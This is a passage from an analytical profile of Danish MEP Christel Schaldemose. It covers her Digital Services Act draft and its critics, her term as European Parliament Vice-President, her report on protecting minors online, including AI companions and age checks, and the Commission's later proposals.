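The special committee on artificial intelligence studied the technology's effects and made recommendations, but it did not write laws. Two other rapporteurs, including Brando Benifei, an Italian from Schaldemose's group, handled the AI Act. Her position on AI in these years is clearest in Article 33a of her DSA draft, which refers to "automated decision-making" and does not mention AI by name.

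That article would have required the largest platforms to give the Commission the information it needed to assess their algorithms. The Commission would have examined whether an algorithm complied with EU law, how it affected fundamental rights and society, and whether the platform had made it resilient enough. The company would have had two weeks to respond to the findings, after which the Commission could have acted to stop an infringement. Schaldemose argued that the risks of automated decisions could "threaten our society as a whole".

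The final law gives the Commission access to the largest platforms' algorithms when it supervises them. After the April deal, Schaldemose counted algorithmic transparency among the Parliament's "important achievements". But the platforms and the auditors they pay are now mainly responsible for the regular assessment that she wanted the Commission to do.

### Objections from three sides

Platform companies thought the draft covered too much. DOT Europe (2021), which represents online and technology companies, called her additions "unclear, unfair and unworkable". It said she had added duties on advertising, algorithms and consumer protection without studying their effects, and that many of these subjects belonged in other laws, including the planned AI regulation.

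The complaint about missing evidence had some merit. Schaldemose cited the Commission's impact assessment to show that small firms could afford transparency reports, but she also wanted them to take on most of the other platform duties. She argued that consumer law does not distinguish between large and small companies. The final law exempts small firms from many of these duties. She responded to the wider charge after the committee vote, saying that the Parliament welcomed businesses but wanted to end the digital "Wild West".

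Free-expression groups objected most to the removal deadlines. Schaldemose had modelled them on a German law and set the shorter one for content that could seriously harm public security, public health, consumer safety or "public policy". The EDRi network's *DSA should promote open and fair digital environment* (2021) warned that governments could use the undefined term "public policy" to suppress opponents. It also argued that platforms facing liability would remove too much, and pointed out that similar rules had been declared unconstitutional in France.

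EDRi also attacked a proposal that platforms should need a court's approval before suspending accounts of public interest, such as those of politicians. Several platforms had suspended Donald Trump a few months earlier, and Schaldemose did not want companies to make such decisions alone. EDRi replied that if platforms could not be trusted to judge politicians' posts fairly, everyone else needed the same protection.

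*Digital Services Act*, a statement by the London-based free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, opposed both proposals and her plan to make it easier to block services that repeatedly broke the law. But it welcomed the stronger user rights she proposed and the step towards feeds without profiling, so it was not opposed to regulation as such.

Schaldemose defended the deadlines by arguing that some content can do great damage quickly, and that they would start only once a platform knew the content was illegal. She had also tried to prevent excessive removals by narrowing the definition of illegal content, so that a video of a speeding car would not count merely because speeding is illegal. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes a similar point about eyewitness videos of possible crimes.

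The critics had the stronger case on the deadlines. A platform that leaves illegal content online risks a lawsuit, but it usually faces little penalty for removing a lawful post. A 24-hour limit would have given platforms more reason to delete posts before reviewing them. The Parliament dropped the fixed deadlines in its January 2022 position, before the trilogues began. The final law has no special rule for politicians either, and it allows services to be blocked only as a last resort, for serious crimes that threaten people's lives or safety.

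Others thought the law did not go far enough. Campaigners wanted tougher rules on advertising and enforcement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Several MEPs, including the German Green Alexandra Geese and the Dutch Social Democrat Paul Tang, wanted to end tracking-based advertising. The German Pirate Patrick Breyer, who handled the proposal for the civil liberties committee, campaigned for a right to use online services anonymously. The Parliament included such a right in its January position but did not get it into the final law.

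Schaldemose pointed to the advertising bans and the new choices for users. When IMCO endorsed the deal in June 2022, she said it would "regulate the core of the platforms’ business model" (European Parliament, *Internal Market Committee endorses agreement on Digital Services Act*). That overstated its effect, since companies can still profile most adults and sell advertising based on those profiles.

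She had shared much of the critics' concern about enforcement. Companies often choose their EU base, and she did not want any member state to become a "safe haven" for platforms. The final law went further than her draft by giving the Commission sole responsibility for supervising the special duties of the largest platforms, which the Council had also supported. She had wanted to oblige the Commission to act when it had reason to suspect one of these platforms of breaking the law, but the final text lets it decide whether to open a case.

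## Vice-President of the Parliament, 2024 to 2026

Schaldemose led the Social Democratic list at the election of 9 June 2024 and won 142,198 personal votes, about fifteen times as many as in 2004. In Denmark, only Kira Marie Peter-Hansen of the Socialist People's Party and the Liberal Morten Løkkegaard won more. Her party fell to 15.6% of the vote but kept three seats, now out of 15. This time her votes helped elect others on the list, including Niels Fuglsang, who took the second seat with 29,135 personal votes.

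Five weeks later, on 16 July, the new Parliament elected its 14 Vice-Presidents. They serve for half a term, and MEPs choose them in a secret ballot in which each member can support several candidates. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament’s new Bureau elected* (2024), there were 665 valid votes, so a candidate needed 333 to win in the first round. Schaldemose got 378 and came eighth, one vote ahead of the Spanish Social Democrat Javi López.

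The ballot had limited competition, because the groups try to share the posts according to their size and only 17 candidates stood for 14 posts. The three who lost all came from the two groups furthest to the right. Getting one of the five places that went to the Socialists and Democrats was probably harder for Schaldemose than winning the ballot. Still, most of her votes came from outside her group, which had only 136 members.

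### What a Vice-President decides

The Vice-Presidents sit in the Bureau with the President and, in an advisory role, the five Quaestors. The Bureau writes the first draft of the Parliament's own budget and decides on staff and organisation. Vice-Presidents also take turns chairing plenary debates, where they give members the floor and cut them off when their time is up. Politiken centred the headline of its anniversary interview with Schaldemose on her gavel.

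Vice-Presidents have no special say over legislation. The group leaders and the President set the plenary agenda. A Vice-President votes like any other MEP and can go on working in committee, as Schaldemose has done in IMCO.

The President assigns each Vice-President's duties. By April 2026, according to the European Parliament, Schaldemose chaired the Bureau's working group on digital transformation, cybersecurity and information security. She also stood in for the President at the parliamentary side of the G7 and G20, and in relations with the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area. She shared responsibility for the Nordic, Baltic and Arctic countries with Roberts Zīle of Latvia, and for Asia with Martin Hojsík of Slovakia. Much of this work is protocol. For example, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, came to speak in Strasbourg in September 2026, she rode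 with him from his hotel.

The working group's subject overlaps with the newer problem of MEPs using AI to write amendments, which sometimes refer to laws that do not exist. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that in November 2026 the administration was preparing guidelines for the Parliament's leadership. MEPs would have to be open about their use of AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check the results. Staff have had to label such work since 2024, but members have not. Binding rules for members may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure, which would go through the constitutional affairs committee.

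Stanciuc does not mention Schaldemose's working group when describing the plan. The group may well advise on the guidelines, and she will probably get to discuss them in the Bureau, but the administration is responsible for drafting them.

### The report on minors online

Her largest file of these years was an own-initiative report for IMCO on protecting minors online. Her first draft, of 15 May 2025, dealt mainly with how companies design their services. She wanted mandatory "safety by design", a common European age check, and action on dark patterns and on games that push children to spend. Stieffatre pointed out in *Christel Schaldemose wants to see a stricter 'Digital Fairness Act'* that most of these complaints were already in a resolution of December 2023.

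The minimum age of 16, the demand that later made the headlines, seems to have come out of the negotiations. According to Tamim's *IMCO to Vote Next Week on Protection of Minors Online*, Schaldemose was still describing an EU-wide limit as a possibility in September. The European People's Party, the largest group, already wanted parental consent for everyone under 16, and the final text is very close to this position. Agence Europe's *Digital majority* also describes the limit as a compromise between the main groups.

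IMCO adopted the report on 16 October 2025 by 32 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it on 26 November by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Protection of minors online*.

Under *Protection of minors online* (2025), a resolution the European Parliament adopted, children under 13 could not use social media even with a parent's permission, and those aged 13 to 15 would need that permission. The age limit of 16 would also cover video-sharing platforms and AI companions that present risks to minors. MEPs left it to an expert panel announced by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to assess whether the absolute limit of 13 should apply to those services too.

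The evidence in the resolution supports concern more strongly than any particular age limit. MEPs cite a finding that one in four children and young people show "problematic" or "dysfunctional" smartphone use. Much of the other evidence is associations between heavy use and anxiety, depression or poor impulse control. These could partly run the other way, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. The resolution does not explain why 16 is better than 15, the age Denmark's government had agreed on earlier that month, according to DW.

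The case for changing the design of the services is stronger because it depends less on choosing the right minimum age. MEPs asked the Commission to ban the most harmful addictive practices for minors and have others switched off by default. They named endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, rewards for daily use and penalties for staying away. They also wanted to ban loot boxes, which are paid prize draws, in games minors are likely to play.

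The non-binding text called for recommender systems to stop choosing content for minors by profiling them or predicting what will keep them watching. In her DSA draft, Schaldemose had proposed turning profiling off by default for everyone, but that proposal failed. This time she won the Parliament's support for a stricter measure that covered only minors.

The resolution also contains a request to consider making senior managers personally liable when a company seriously and persistently fails to protect minors.

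### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. They can remember earlier conversations and answer at any hour, which makes them attractive to lonely teenagers and hard to leave. MEPs warned in the resolution that such systems could distort children's sense of reality and harm their mental health, and referred to suicides.

Apart from the age limit, they asked the Commission to consider more safeguards and transparency, an easy way for children to end a conversation, and a ban on human-like features. The ban was meant to stop chatbots from nudging children into buying things, but it would be difficult to write into law because a name, a voice and a friendly tone are all human-like, and a companion chatbot consists of little else. A ban on particular sales techniques, or on messages that make a child feel guilty for logging off, would be easier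 to enforce.

Existing law only partly covers these products. The European Commission wrote in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026) that chatbots could come under the DSA if they were built into a service it had designated, as Grok is on X. A separate companion app may therefore avoid the DSA's heaviest duties. The AI Act requires companies to make clear that users are talking to a machine, but a child who knows this can still become attached to the machine.

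The resolution also covers AI toys, which brought Schaldemose back to her old subject. When AI performs a safety function in a toy, the usual rule for toys applies, and the toy needs an outside assessment unless the maker has applied the relevant standards.

### Age checks and privacy

A platform cannot keep out 12-year-olds without checking everyone's age, so the age limit affects adults too. Elisabeth Dieringer-Granza, of the right-wing Patriots for Europe, warned of state surveillance. Kosma Złotowski, of the European Conservatives and Reformists, thought parents should decide and opposed online identity checks. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens supported age checks in principle but rejected systems that guess a person's age, and she feared that protection would become another reason to track people. *Protecting children or controlling the web* (Szczepanski, 2025) described a wider worry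 that the report opened the way to more intrusive control of what people do online.

MEPs' reply in the resolution is mostly technical. Suppose a 17-year-old wants to open an account. An app on her phone holds proof of her age from a trusted source. When the platform checks whether she is over 16, the app sends back a yes or no without her name or date of birth. MEPs also asked that neither governments nor platforms be able to trace where people had used the app. They recommended zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

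This is a reasonable answer to the fear that platforms will collect copies of passports. The system was still incomplete when the Commission replied in the spring of 2026. Several member states were testing the EU's age-verification app, and work on zero-knowledge proofs continued. Trust also depends on future governments leaving the safeguards alone, which no technical design can guarantee.

Złotowski's point about parents is strongest for children under 13, because the resolution would overrule their parents. Parents would still decide for children between 13 and 15. MEPs also conceded that children easily get round today's checks and that age assurance is no "silver bullet", so they would keep the platforms responsible for safe design.

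### From the report to two proposed laws

Schaldemose wanted the report to guide the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission had already promised. On 26 January 2026 she complained in IMCO that a proposal made at the end of the year might not protect anyone for years, according to the EU Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation* (2026). Officials answered that the schedule was already "super tight".

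MEPs' request for action against apps that use AI to make nude images of real people moved faster than the others. The Commission concluded that the AI Act's existing bans did not cover these apps. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to add a ban, as the European Parliament's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* page records, and the ban has applied since December. Schaldemose's report was one of several sources of pressure, and the Commission had already opened an investigation into sexualised images from Grok in January.

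The age limit went into a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented on 17 September 2026. Under it, children under 13 could not have accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" set up by their parents, with limited contacts and an hour of use a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The proposal would also switch off AI chatbots for minors and allow fines of up to 6% (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

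The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new duties. The most interesting addition for Schaldemose's career is a general ban on deceptive design. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover every trader with an online interface and so close the gaps in the DSA's ban on dark patterns.

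| | Parliament's resolution, November 2025 | Commission's proposals, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for social media | 16, or 13 with a parent's consent | 15, or 13 with a restricted account run by a parent |
| AI companions and chatbots | 16 without a parent's consent, where they present risks | Chatbots switched off for minors |
| Ads based on profiling minors | Ban for all traders and digital services | Ban where the trader is reasonably certain that the user is a minor |
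| Deceptive design | Longer list of banned practices | General ban, plus a list that the Commission can extend |
| Paid currencies in games | Action on the risks to minors | Off for minors until a parent agrees; prices also in real money |

The proposals clearly resemble her report, but the report did not necessarily cause them. The Commission had planned the Digital Fairness Act before she wrote her draft, and several governments were preparing their own age limits. Her report probably mattered most for the age limit, because it showed the Commission that a large majority in the Parliament would support one.

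The proposal keeps some of the old weaknesses. Traders would not have to collect more data to identify minors, which protects privacy but lets a company that knows little about its users go on as before. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed the new bans but argued that the proposal still left too much to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) saw many valuable ideas but had doubts about the law's scope and coherence.

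Both proposals still need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council to become law. The Parliament had not named a rapporteur for the Digital Fairness Act by mid-November, so Schaldemose has no formal role in it beyond her seat on IMCO.

### The dispute with Washington

American criticism of the DSA grew sharper after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration and Republicans in Congress called the law censorship and an attack on American companies. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Later that month the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had presented the law, and on four leaders of organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

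The critics' one good argument is that large platforms often use the same rules everywhere, so European pressure can affect what Americans may post. Breton gave them an example in August 2024, when he warned Elon Musk about the DSA just before Musk interviewed Trump on X. But the law does not require platforms to remove lawful posts, it gives users a right to challenge removals, and it applies to European and Chinese companies too. It is also strange to defend free speech by barring people from the United States for writing or supporting a law.

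Politiken introduces Schaldemose as the one who takes on the Americans over tech. In her recorded responses, she has mostly called for more regulation. In the November 2025 debate on minors, she told platforms that "your services are not designed for children. And the experiment ends here", according to TechRepublic's *EU Lawmakers Push for 16+ Social Media Age Limit*. Washington was then pressing the EU to relax its digital rules in return for better trade terms. In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, she asked the Commission about stronger liability for platforms or their managers, since the largest companies could shrug off fines.

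IMCO invited Breton to discuss the sanctions. On 24 March 2026, it also invited the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin, who had written a reply to a critical report from the House Judiciary Committee. The Parliament's short account of the two meetings does not quote Schaldemose.

The dispute makes one of her defeats in 2022 look more important. She had wanted the DSA to oblige the Commission to open cases, but the law leaves that decision to the Commission. The Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, can therefore give way to American pressure by opening fewer cases, without changing the law.

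### Simpler rules, up to a point

In 2026, Schaldemose worked on making product law easier to follow. She was shadow rapporteur for two IMCO reports from February that amend 13 directives and seven regulations, on products from lifts and measuring instruments to batteries. Their aims include replacing paper documents with digital ones and letting the Commission write "common specifications" where suitable European standards are missing. A drawback of common specifications is that officials would write technical rules that standards bodies normally negotiate with industry and other interested parties.

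In August she went further and criticised a law she had voted for, the EU's 2024 packaging regulation. The regulation, which among other things limits the empty space in parcels, had just begun to apply. She conceded to Jyllands-Posten that the rules had become too complex and bureaucratic, according to *Hun stemte selv for ny EU-lov* (Krøll, 2026). She did not regret the aim but had become unsure whether Brussels was going about things the right way.

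That is an unusual admission from someone who has spent twenty years writing such rules. A month later, however, she argued in Børsen's *Vi redder ikke Europas bilindustri ved at sætte omstillingen i bakgear* (2026) against easing the requirements for carmakers and postponing their transition yet again. She seems to accept simpler ways of reaching a goal but not a weaker goal. That distinction is harder to keep in practice because companies usually describe the requirements they dislike as bureaucracy. The Digital Fairness Act will also test it, because the act contains many new duties and gives companies only 12 months to prepare.

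After Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen angered members of the Socialists and Democrats group by using the word "befolkningsudskiftning" (population replacement), Schaldemose said in November 2026 that Frederiksen and the Danish Social Democrats had nothing to be ashamed of. She welcomed a debate on migration but did not expect the group, which opposes return centres outside the EU, to move towards the Danish position, according to B.T.'s *Schaldemose er klar til debat med EU-socialdemokrater om migration* (2026).

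### The next Bureau

The present Bureau's term ends in January 2027, when MEPs will elect a President, 14 Vice-Presidents and five Quaestors for the rest of the parliamentary term. To stand again, Schaldemose would need a new nomination from her group or from at least a twentieth of all MEPs. In early December 2026 it was not publicly known whether she would stand. Her seat in the Parliament runs until the 2029 election regardless of the result.
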